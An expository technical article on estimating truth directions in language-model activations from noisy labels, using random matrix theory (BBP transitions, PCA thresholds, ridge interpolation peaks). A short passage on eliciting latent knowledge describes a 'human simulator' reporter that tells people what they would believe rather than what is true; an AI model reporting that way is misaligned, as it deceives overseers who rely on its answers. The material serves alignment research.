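# Recovering a concept direction from noisy labels: when it works and when it fails abruptly

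## What does it mean to recover a concept direction from noisy labels?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Many concepts, such as whether a statement is true, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Recovering a concept direction means estimating one of these directions from examples. The examples often carry labels such as "true" and "false", and on hard questions some of the labels are wrong. High-dimensional statistics, which studies estimation with about as many unknowns as observations, addresses how many examples the estimate needs, how many wrong labels it can tolerate, and whether it gets worse gradually or fails abruptly. Many of the answers come from random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries.

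### Activations, probes and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) works mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The paper uses the vector at each statement's last token, because it is the only one computed from the whole statement. At any given layer, each statement is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

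A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors without changing the model. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with one weight for each, and outputs "true" when the sum is positive. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation, fit the weights by logistic regression, and take the resulting weight vector as the truth direction at that layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also use a cruder method that needs no optimization, subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Fine-tuning instead continues training the model's own weights on the labelled examples, so the activations can change too.

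### Why a concept might be a direction

The idea of a concept direction predates today's models. In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed step that one could add to any word. Some of the best evidence for a truth direction is that probes trained on one topic work on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences comparing two numbers and tested them on sentences such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". On the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes got more than 95% right.

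*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether wording alone could explain that by training classifiers on only the characters and words of the statements. These text-only classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99 within the number comparisons, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the probe found more than wording. On the transfer to Spanish, they fell to 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes reached 0.97, so wording alone doesn't explain the transfer result.

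Marks and Tegmark also added the estimated direction to the activations of false statements and measured how strongly this made the model label them as true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the same confidence as for a true statement). In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions estimated from statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33. Yet the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe that classifies well evidently may not have found a good direction.

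It is less clear why ordinary training should produce such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this can happen, using a one-layer model. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, tracking truth helps to predict the next words. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly.

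This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has not been established. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version: some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and numbers in a spiral. The weak version is too hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature that isn't a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim, and say whether the feature can merely be read from the model or whether the model uses it to produce its output.

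Whether a direction works on new kinds of text depends a good deal on the layer. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at layers 4 to 10, it labeled almost all the true negated statements false and the false ones true. The same kind of probe at middle layers classified both affirmative and negated statements well. Even then, truth may need more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from earlier work that found a two-dimensional subspace, in which one direction represents whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. "The" concept direction therefore means a direction for one concept, at one layer, over one kind of text.

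### Why the labels are imperfect

A wrong direction is a more serious problem when people can't reliably label statements correctly. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about such tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer can reliably tell whether the code is safe, but it is plausible that a model able to write it has some internal representation of what it does. On this view, the labels only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows", which means getting out of the model what it already represents rather than teaching it something new. The paper studies elicitation by having a less capable model (the weak supervisor) label the training data of a more capable one (the strong student). Weak-to-strong generalization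 occurs when the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The system can predict what the cameras will show, even when a thief has tampered with them. Its designers train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the system's own picture of the room into an answer, while another, the human simulator, gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two agree on easy cases, but the human simulator fits the labels better wherever the human labellers make a mistake.

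*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives some reason to think the desired information is usually present, citing models' ability to estimate whether their own answers are right and probes that find truth-related directions without labels. Neither observation guarantees that training on imperfect labels will find the right direction. To study whether it will, it helps to have a case simple enough to calculate.

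### Two clusters in 4,096 dimensions

Let each statement have a true label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let its activation vector be

x = yμ + z.

Here μ is a fixed vector and z is standard Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in each of d = 4,096 dimensions. True statements form a cloud centered at μ, and false statements form one centered at −μ. The concept direction is the unit vector v = μ/‖μ‖, and ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the two centers.

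Suppose first that nobody has labelled anything. The average of x is zero, because the two clouds balance. The covariance of x is the average of xxᵀ, and since the noise is independent of y the cross terms vanish, which leaves

μμᵀ + I = I + λvvᵀ, with λ = ‖μ‖².

The variance is 1 + λ along v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Statisticians call this single high-variance direction a spike, and λ is its strength. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same covariance to model a concept that pretraining has picked out, but with a single Gaussian cloud instead of two clusters.

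Now take any estimate u of the direction, also of length 1. Its overlap with the truth is c = |u·v|, the absolute cosine of the angle between them: 0 when u carries no information and 1 when it is exact. Projecting an activation onto u gives

u·x = y c‖μ‖ + g,

where g is a single standard normal number and u points the right way round. The classifier that reads off the sign of u·x is right whenever the noise g fails to overturn the first term, and this happens with probability Φ(c‖μ‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At ‖μ‖ = 1:

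| Overlap c | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.016 (typical of a random direction) | 50.6% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 0.9 | 81.6% |
| 1 | 84.1% |

No classifier can exceed 84% accuracy here, even with perfect knowledge of v, because the clouds are partly mixed together. At ‖μ‖ = 2 the maximum rises to 98%, and the 84% that a perfect direction achieved before now corresponds to an overlap of only 0.5.

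The example is easier than a real model in one respect, because its noise is equally strong in all directions, which makes the best classifier and the concept direction the same vector. Real activations vary along many other features, some of them not at right angles to the concept. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression then tilts away from the concept direction to cancel the interference. This improves its classification but reduces its overlap with the concept direction, which may be part of why their two probes performed so differently under intervention.

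### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the labels contain random errors, meaning that each label flips with probability ε (the flip rate), independently of everything else. The noisy label equals y with probability 1 − ε and −y with probability ε, so on average it equals (1 − 2ε)y. The factor b = 1 − 2ε is the label signal that remains. It is 1 for perfect labels, 0.4 at a flip rate of 30%, and 0 when the labels are coin tosses. If we multiply each activation by its noisy label and average over many statements, the result approaches bμ, so the flips shorten the vector without changing its direction.

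This is why a student can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. With 30% of labels flipped and ‖μ‖ = 1, the labels are right 70% of the time, and any direction with an overlap above about 0.52 does better than that. Testing against the noisy labels would not show this improvement, because even the exact direction would agree with them only 64% of the time.

Systematic errors follow some other feature of the input. For example, a labeller who holds a common misconception gets the same statements wrong every time. The labels then partly match a rival concept, such as "what this labeller believes", which has its own direction that also predicts them. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it converges on the wrong direction. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the example in this way, and that they are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

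A recovered direction can track something other than the intended concept even when no labeller has made a mistake. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from finite data can pick up other factors that co-occur with the concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that most of the elicitation methods they tried on politicians' statements sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Political leaning was more prominent than factual correctness in the model they used. Marks and Tegmark, who used only simple and uncontroversial statements, concede that their experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

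### What a phase transition is

Classical statistics fixes the number of dimensions d and lets the number of samples n grow, so any nonzero signal eventually becomes detectable. In probing, n is rarely that large relative to d. The datasets of Marks and Tegmark range from 354 to 31,960 statements. The relevant quantity is the sampling ratio α = n/d, which in 4,096 dimensions would be 0.09 for the smallest dataset and 7.8 for the largest. The theory therefore lets n and d grow together while α stays fixed, so each new dimension brings a fixed number of new samples but also another direction in which noise can affect the estimate.

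In such a space, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A random direction has an overlap with v of about 1/√d, which is 1/64 at d = 4,096 and goes to zero as d grows. An estimate achieves weak recovery if its overlap stays above some positive number, however small, as d grows. An overlap that stays at 0.1 is enough, though in the running example it improves accuracy over guessing by only four percentage points.

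In this setting, a phase transition is a threshold where the limiting overlap is exactly zero on one side and positive on the other. Ros (2025), in *High-dimensional random landscapes*, works through a standard case in which a hidden direction of strength r is added to a large symmetric matrix of noise of strength σ. The natural estimate of the hidden direction is the top eigenvector, the direction that the noisy matrix stretches most. The overlap between the two tends to zero when r is at or below σ, but is positive and grows with r when r is above σ. This is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The spike in the running example follows a version of it with its own formula.

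In this matrix problem, the overlap rises from zero steeply but continuously at the threshold. In the corresponding problem for tensors, which are arrays with three or more indices, Ros finds a jump. Both failures are abrupt in the sense that over a range of signal strengths, a somewhat stronger signal doesn't increase the overlap. When recovery fades gradually, any increase in signal increases the overlap.

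A threshold may apply to one method or to all methods. Ros notes that for the noisy matrix, under certain assumptions about the hidden vector, no estimator works below r = σ. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Multi-View Spiked Wigner Models* (2026) proves that the two kinds of threshold also match for several kinds of signal spread over more than one noisy matrix. *Phase transition in the spiked random tensor with Rademacher prior* (2017) identifies a critical signal strength for tensors below which weak recovery is impossible by any method. Where the two kinds of threshold differ, a better method may work even if the usual one fails.

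Real models have finitely many dimensions, so experiments don't show an overlap of exactly zero. For an N × N matrix, Ros gives a blurred region around the threshold with a width of order N^(−1/3). At N = 4,096 that is 1/16, or roughly 6% of the critical strength, up to a constant. A plot of overlap against signal would start near 0.016 and bend upwards over a narrow range. At N = 512 the blurred region would be twice as wide.

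Information about v can come from three sources. Unlabelled activations contain the spike, but *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* notes that an axis found without labels is known only up to its sign, so something else must determine which end is "true". Labels, if their errors are random, contribute an average pull of bμ, which also determines the sign. The third source is what the model learned in pretraining. Yao and colleagues treat this as a warm start, an initial overlap with the concept direction that does not shrink as the dimension d grows, whereas a random start has an overlap of only 1/√d.

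## Why does a concept show up in unlabelled activations only above a threshold?

In the running example, activations have variance 1 + λ along the concept direction v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With unlimited data nobody would need labels to find v, because it would be enough to measure the variance in every direction and pick the largest. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same with a finite sample. From n activations x₁, …, xₙ it forms the sample covariance matrix

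S = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)

and computes its eigenvectors. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies most, and its eigenvalue is the variance there. The trouble is that a finite sample of pure noise also varies more in some directions than in others, and in 4,096 dimensions the differences are large.

### How noise spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose the activations contain no concept, so the true variance is 1 in every direction. Along one fixed direction, the sample variance of 8,192 activations is typically within about 2% of 1. But PCA uses those same activations to find the direction with the largest sample variance in a 4,096-dimensional space, and noise alone makes that variance, the top eigenvalue, about 2.9.

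Marchenko and Pastur worked out the general pattern in 1967. If n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, the eigenvalues of pure noise fill an interval, called the bulk, from

t₋ = (1 − √(d/n))² to t₊ = (1 + √(d/n))²,

and their density at a point t inside it is √((t₊ − t)(t − t₋)) / (2π(d/n)t). With fewer samples than dimensions, the remaining d − n eigenvalues are exactly zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the law with 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions. The eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91, and anyone who saw only that list could easily conclude that the data had some low-dimensional structure.

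### When a spike separates from the bulk

*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) derives what happens when the concept is added back to the activations, using little more than linear algebra.

If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis is v, the top left entry of S is the sample variance along v, which approaches 1 + λ. The block for the other d − 1 coordinates contains only noise, and we can rotate those coordinates to make it diagonal, with the noise eigenvalues t₂, …, t_d as its entries. The only other nonzero entries are in the first row and first column. They are the sample covariances b₂, …, b_d between v and each noise direction, whose true values are zero and which are nonzero here only because the sample is finite.

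Let (1, w₂, …, w_d) be an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue ℓ. Row j of the eigenvector equation reads b_j + t_j w_j = ℓw_j, so w_j = b_j/(ℓ − t_j). Substituting this into the first row gives the secular equation:

ℓ = 1 + λ + Σ b_j²/(ℓ − t_j).

On average b_j² is (1 + λ)t_j/n. When n and d are large, the sum therefore settles down and the equation becomes

ℓ = (1 + λ)(1 + (d/n)G(ℓ)),

where G(ℓ) is the average of t/(ℓ − t) over the noise eigenvalues t.

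A separate eigenvalue exists if this equation has a solution beyond the edge of the bulk. As ℓ increases past the edge, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they cross only if the right side starts out larger. At the edge, G equals √(n/d), as *Mathematics of Data Science* calculates from the density above. The condition is therefore

(1 + λ)(1 + √(d/n)) > (1 + √(d/n))²,

which simplifies to λ > √(d/n). This is the BBP transition for a sample covariance matrix. Above it, the solution is

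ℓ = (1 + λ)(1 + d/(nλ)),

and below it the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk, where it would be without any concept.

The textbook simulates 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, where the threshold is λ = 0.71. A spike of 1.5 produced an eigenvalue well outside the bulk, while the eigenvalue histogram for a spike of 0.5 looked the same as for pure noise.

A spike of 0.71 is enough here, even though it gives a true variance of only 1.71 along v and noise alone produces eigenvalues up to 2.91. This is because noise also raises the spike's own eigenvalue, as the top eigenvector tilts towards noise directions that happen to covary with v in the sample. The sum in the secular equation represents this tilt. The tilt helps lift the concept's eigenvalue out of the bulk, but it also pulls the eigenvector away from v.

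### How close the top eigenvector comes

The same algebra gives the overlap c. The eigenvector has entry 1 along v and entries b_j/(ℓ − t_j) elsewhere, so

c² = 1 / (1 + Σ b_j²/(ℓ − t_j)²).

In the limit, with α = n/d, this becomes

c² = (αλ² − 1)/(αλ² + λ) if αλ² > 1, and 0 otherwise.

Physicists obtained these results in the 1990s by a non-rigorous method. Researchers also call the effect "retarded learning", because nothing is learned until the sample reaches a critical size. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved the eigenvalue transition in 2005 for complex-valued Gaussian data. Nadler's version requires only that the signal along v have a finite fourth moment, so it covers two clusters as well as a single stretched cloud. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) still uses the formulas as the classical benchmark and stresses that PCA can fail in this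 way even when the data are perfectly Gaussian.

In the running example with ‖μ‖ = 1, the spike strength λ is also 1 and the threshold is n = d = 4,096:

| Activations n | Edge of the bulk | Concept's eigenvalue | Squared overlap c² | Overlap c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.83 | none | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 4.00 | none | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6,144 | 3.30 | 3.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 67% |
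| 8,192 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 72% |
| 20,480 | 2.09 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 79% |
| 40,960 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 82% |

The last column assumes someone has identified which end of the axis is "true". Most of the improvement comes soon after the threshold. Just above it, c² grows in proportion to the number of samples beyond the threshold, so c grows as the square root of that number, which rises steeply at first. Doubling the activations from 20,480 to 40,960 adds only two or three percentage points.

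Halving the distance between the clusters multiplies the required number of activations by 16, because λ = ‖μ‖² and so the condition αλ² > 1 means n > d/‖μ‖⁴. The threshold is 65,536 activations at ‖μ‖ = 0.5 and 256 at ‖μ‖ = 2.

In this idealized model, PCA on 354 statements in 4,096 dimensions, the size of one of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, finds a concept only if ‖μ‖ is above 1.84. At that point a perfect probe would already be 97% accurate. With 31,960 statements, the size of another of their datasets, the threshold falls to ‖μ‖ = 0.60, where a perfect probe would be 73% accurate. PCA on a small unlabelled sample therefore finds only concepts that are almost completely separated in the activations.

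### Detecting a concept and estimating its direction

Detecting that a concept is present gives less information than recovering its direction, and Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026) define the two tasks separately in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*. A test distinguishes a spiked matrix from pure noise if its probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss both go to zero as the dimension grows. PCA achieves detection and weak recovery at the same threshold, because an eigenvalue separate from the rest shows that a spike is present and its eigenvector estimates the direction.

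Below the threshold, it can be possible to detect a spike slightly better than chance without being able to find its direction. For example, with n = 2,048, d = 4,096 and λ = 1, the spike raises the total variance across all dimensions by 1 on average, while the total for pure noise fluctuates with a standard deviation of √(2d/n) = 2. Someone who knew the noise level exactly could use the total to guess whether there was a spike, and would be right about 60% of the time. Doubling both n and d would not improve the guess, and the total variance contains no information about direction.

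*Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013) derives how powerful such tests can be below the threshold. When v is equally likely to point in any direction, no test there is reliable, but some beat random guessing, as *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016) summarizes the result. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) points out that no test based on a fixed number of top eigenvalues has the best possible power in this regime.

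### When a better method beats the threshold

Below the BBP transition, no method can weakly recover a direction that could point anywhere, so the failure isn't specific to PCA. *Sparse PCA* (Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov, 2024) states this limit for Gaussian samples. The limit doesn't formally settle the two-cluster case, where the way activations cluster gives information that the covariance matrix leaves out.

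A better method than PCA needs extra knowledge about v, and not every kind lowers the threshold. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* shows that no test can reliably detect a spike of extra variance below the PCA threshold, even if we know that all the coordinates of v have the same size and only their signs are unknown. Approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms that can use knowledge about the coordinates, often has the same threshold as PCA but gives more accurate estimates above it.

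Sparsity lowers the threshold. Suppose only m of the d coordinates of v are nonzero, all of the same size. The concept then adds a covariance of about λ/m, up to sign, to each pair of those coordinates, while noise adds about 1/√n to every pair. If m is small enough compared with √n, the concept's covariances are larger than the noise. Covariance thresholding sets the small entries of S to zero, takes the top eigenvector of what remains, and keeps its largest coordinates. This works even where ordinary PCA finds nothing. At n = 4,096, √n is 64, so the concept can occupy at most a few dozen of the 4,096 coordinates, up to a constant that depends on λ.

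With more nonzero coordinates than that, recovery can still be possible in principle. Searching every set of m coordinates succeeds as long as m log d is below roughly n, which allows several hundred coordinates at n = 4,096. But the search takes exponential time, and there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can replace it when m is much larger than √n. Feldman and colleagues found that in the border case, where m is proportional to √n, thresholded covariance matrices also have a BBP transition. With the best threshold function, this transition always occurs at a weaker spike than PCA's, but the advantage disappears as m/√n grows.

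This exception applies to probing only when the analyst knows in advance a set of coordinates in which the concept is sparse. It does not help when the direction's weight is spread over thousands of activations.

### How sharp the threshold is in 4,096 dimensions

The formulas hold in the limit of infinite n and d. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (Bloemendal and Virág, 2011) derives how the largest eigenvalue behaves near the threshold at finite size. Under its scaling, the transition is spread over a relative range of spike strengths of about (n^(−1/2) + d^(−1/2))^(2/3), which is 10% at n = d = 4,096, up to a constant factor. Since the required n is proportional to 1/λ², this corresponds to about 20% in the number of samples, or a range of roughly 3,300 to 5,000 activations at ‖μ‖ = 1.

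Inside this window, the limiting overlap of zero is a poor prediction. For an N × N noise matrix with an added spike, Bao and Wang (2020), in *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition*, proved that the top eigenvector's squared overlap with the spike is of order N^(−1/3) near the threshold, compared with 1/N for an unrelated direction. For N = 4,096, the overlap is then around 1/4 instead of 1/64, up to a constant. Eigenvectors just below the top one also partly align with the spike. The proof covers only complex Gaussian matrices. Bao and Wang expect the same method to work for complex covariance matrices, but real-valued data such as activations need a different one.

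A single dataset can behave much less smoothly than these averages. Nadler simulated a spike of strength 4 in 600 dimensions while adding samples one at a time. The threshold in that setting is 37.5 samples. The overlap rose as expected, but at 77 samples, about twice the threshold, it suddenly collapsed before returning to around 0.5. At n = 77, the formulas put the concept's eigenvalue at 14.7 and the edge of the bulk at 14.4, so a small fluctuation can push a noise eigenvalue above the concept's. PCA then returns a noise eigenvector, which points in a random direction. Nadler warns that the same thing can happen when researchers resample their data to check whether an estimate is stable.

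### When the overlap jumps

In every case so far, the limiting overlap starts from zero and grows continuously. This is because the density of noise eigenvalues near the edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk shrinks like the square root of the distance to the edge. That leaves enough eigenvalues close to the edge that the sum of b_j²/(ℓ − t_j)² in the formula for c² goes to infinity as ℓ approaches the edge from above, so c² goes to zero.

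In *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026) examined the case where noise eigenvalues are rarer near the edge of the spectrum. If their density vanishes faster than linearly at the edge, the corresponding sum stays finite, and the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold. One of their two examples is a covariance matrix in which each noise sample has a random weight. The overlap jumps when weights near the maximum are rare enough and the number of samples is small enough relative to the dimension. With more samples, the density near the edge returns to its usual square-root form and the transition becomes continuous.

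At finite size, recovery can be easier when the transition is a jump than when it is continuous. Bocchi and colleagues simulated 10,000 random matrices for each setting. Well below the theoretical threshold, the top eigenvector often overlapped substantially with the spike, though the size of the overlap varied a lot between matrices. The width of this early region shrinks only as N^(−1/a), where a is greater than 2 and the eigenvalue density near the edge vanishes as the distance to the edge raised to the power a − 1. They connect this with earlier work on small two-layer neural networks, where adding more hidden units than the task needs made the transition discontinuous and moved it to smaller datasets.

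The transition in the running example is continuous because every activation has the same weight and the noise is equal in all directions. Real activations satisfy neither assumption exactly. Their transition could conceivably be a jump if, for instance, some statements produce much larger activations than others, but Bocchi and colleagues did not test language models.

Unequal noise also raises the threshold. Nadler considers noise whose variance differs between directions, with many more dimensions than samples. The critical spike then grows by a factor of about √(1 + r²), where r is the standard deviation of the noise variances divided by their mean. At r = 1, this doubles the number of samples needed.

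### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues used PCA to look for a truth direction in this way. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", without labelling which was right. They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted each group's average to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no". One of their methods then took the top principal component of the differences within pairs and classified each pair by whether its projection onto that component was positive or negative.

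The two-cluster model explains why pairs help. One statement in each pair has activation μ plus noise and the other has −μ plus noise, so their difference is ±2μ plus the difference of the two noises. If the noises are independent, their difference has variance 2 in every direction. Rescaling the activation differences to make this variance 1 gives a spike of strength 2‖μ‖², twice the strength for single statements. At ‖μ‖ = 1, the threshold therefore falls by a factor of four, from 4,096 single statements to 1,024 pairs.

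In practice the two statements share almost all of their wording and subject matter, so much of the noise should cancel. If the noise in the two statements has correlation ρ, the spike becomes 2‖μ‖²/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 256 pairs. A good contrast can therefore help more than a lot of extra data, because it raises λ and the number of pairs needed falls with the square of λ.

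Above the threshold, the top component is guaranteed only to overlap with whichever feature varies most across the pairs. If several features have large enough spikes, each produces its own eigenvalue outside the bulk, and PCA ranks them by variance. A more prominent feature can then rank above truth, as political leaning did with most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried. Even when truth ranks first, more unlabelled pairs can't determine its sign, because v and −v produce the same covariance matrix, though a few reliable labels usually could.

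## Do noisy labels that are right on average have a threshold at all?

Labels with random errors have no threshold like the one in the running example, where PCA recovers nothing until it has 4,096 activations. Even when 30% of the labels are wrong, a very simple estimator has a positive overlap with the concept direction at any fixed ratio of labels to dimensions, and the overlap grows gradually as labels are added.

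### Averaging label times activation

The estimator multiplies each activation xᵢ by its noisy label ỹᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and takes the average:

w = (1/n)(ỹ₁x₁ + … + ỹₙxₙ).

Each activation is yᵢμ + zᵢ, so each term in the sum is ỹᵢyᵢμ + ỹᵢzᵢ. The first part averages to bμ, where b = 1 − 2ε is the label signal. In the second part, multiplying Gaussian noise by an independent random sign leaves it Gaussian with the same variance. With many labels we therefore get

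w ≈ bμ + g/√n,

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The first part has squared length b²‖μ‖² and points along the concept direction. The second has squared length close to d/n and, like any random direction here, is almost perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras, the squared overlap is

c² = b²‖μ‖² / (b²‖μ‖² + d/n).

This is above zero for every n/d > 0, unless b or ‖μ‖ is zero. For ‖μ‖ = 1 and d = 4,096 it gives:

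| Labels n | c², no flips | Accuracy | c², 30% flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 354 | 0.08 | 61% | 0.01 | 55% |
| 2,048 | 0.33 | 72% | 0.07 | 61% |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.14 | 64% |
| 8,192 | 0.67 | 79% | 0.24 | 69% |
| 20,480 | 0.83 | 82% | 0.44 | 75% |
| 40,960 | 0.91 | 83% | 0.62 | 78% |

Unlike PCA, averaging doesn't search for a direction, so it can't pick a noise direction instead of v. Its estimate is the signal plus a noise vector, which tilts the estimate away from v.

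Averaging also works better than PCA when the concept is poorly separated. The overlap depends on n only through nb²‖μ‖²/d, so halving the distance between the clusters quadruples the number of labels needed for the same overlap, but raises PCA's threshold by a factor of 16. At ‖μ‖ = 0.5, averaging with 8,192 labels, 30% of them flipped, gives an overlap of 0.27, while PCA needs eight times as many activations to reach its threshold.

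When the clusters are well separated and data is plentiful, PCA without any labels can beat averaging with noisy labels, although it leaves the sign of the direction undetermined. At ‖μ‖ = 1 with 30% of labels flipped, PCA becomes more accurate than averaging at about 6,000 activations. Averaging is the easiest way to show that there is no threshold, but it is not the best use of the data.

The result doesn't require two clusters. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) describes the general condition for Gaussian activations and a label that depends on their projection onto one hidden direction. If some function of the label is correlated with the projection, averaging that function times the activation achieves weak recovery at every n/d > 0. Otherwise, weak recovery is impossible when n/d is small enough.

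The result also doesn't require equal noise in every direction. If the noise has covariance matrix C, the term d/n in the formula becomes tr(C)/n, the total noise variance divided by the number of labels. A few very noisy directions can make this term large, but they don't create a threshold.

### How many extra labels the errors cost

Since only the product nb² matters, random flips multiply the number of labels needed for a given overlap by 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

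| Flip rate ε | Labels needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 2,500 |

In the running example, reaching 80% accuracy takes about 10,000 perfect labels, 62,000 labels if 30% are flipped, or 250,000 if 40% are flipped. So recovery never fails abruptly as the flip rate rises towards one half, but it can easily require more labels than is practical to collect.

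The rule also helps decide how to allocate labels. Suppose three people label each statement, each with an independent 30% error rate, and we average their labels. The estimator then needs about 2.3 times fewer statements than with one label each, but three times as many labels per statement, so the total number of labels rises by about a third. If unlabelled statements are plentiful, it is better to label each one once.

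### Why a fitted probe can fail near n = d

Researchers usually fit a probe's weights instead of averaging. Ridge regression, a standard way to do this, minimizes the squared difference between w·x and the noisy label plus a penalty γ‖w‖². If X is the d × n matrix of activations and ỹ the vector of labels, the solution is

w = (1/n)QXỹ, with Q = (XXᵀ/n + γI)⁻¹.

The vector Xỹ/n is the averaging estimator from before. Fitting multiplies it by Q, which is called a resolvent and depends on all the random activations at once.

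El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculated how accurate the result is when n and d are both large. They first replace Q with a fixed matrix that has the same effect in the limit on quantities such as aᵀQb, where a and b are fixed vectors:

Q̄ = ((μμᵀ + I)/(1 + δ) + γI)⁻¹, where δ = (1/n) tr Q̄.

The number δ measures the effect of high dimension, and goes to zero when n is much larger than d. For a new activation, the output w·x is then Gaussian around +m or −m, depending on the true label. For balanced classes and equal flip rates,

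m = b‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + 1 + γ(1 + δ)).

The flips shrink m by the factor b, but much of the output's variance comes from a term that they don't shrink:

(1 − h)/h, where h = 1 − (d/n)/(1 + γ(1 + δ))².

Without a penalty and with n > d, this term equals d/(n − d), which goes to infinity as n falls towards d. The resulting spike in the error on new data is called the interpolation peak. When n is close to d, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is close to zero, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, so inverting the matrix greatly amplifies the noise along the corresponding eigenvector. At n = d, the probe has just enough weights to match every label exactly, including the wrong ones.

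Below n = d many choices of weights match every label. The solution with the smallest weights is less extreme than the only one available at n = d, so the probe improves again. With 30% flips and ‖μ‖ = 1, the formulas give:

| Labels n | No penalty | γ = 1 | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| 4,096 | 50% | 61% | 64% |
| 8,192 | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| 20,480 | 65% | 70% | 75% |
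| 40,960 | 70% | 74% | 78% |

Without a penalty, doubling the labels from 2,048 to 4,096 reduces the probe's accuracy to chance. The fitting method causes this failure, and the concept can still be recovered from 4,096 labels. The same failure happens with perfect labels, where for n > d the squared overlap of the unpenalized fit is 1 − d/n times that of averaging.

A penalty removes the peak because it adds γ to every eigenvalue before the inversion. As γ grows, Q becomes proportional to the identity matrix and the fit turns into averaging, which is why averaging does best throughout this table. That ranking depends on the noise being equal in all directions. When it isn't, some fitting can improve classification by giving less weight to noisy directions, and a moderate penalty may work best.

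### Correcting for known flip rates

Labellers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Let ε₊ be the chance that a true statement gets the label "false", and ε₋ the chance that a false statement gets the label "true". If both rates are known, a standard correction by Natarajan and colleagues changes the loss so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on the true labels.

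For squared loss, this amounts to changing the label values. With ε₊ = 0.4 and ε₋ = 0.3, "true" counts as +3.67 instead of +1, and "false" as −3 instead of −1. The label of a true statement then averages 0.6 × 3.67 − 0.4 × 3 = 1, and that of a false statement averages −1, as they should.

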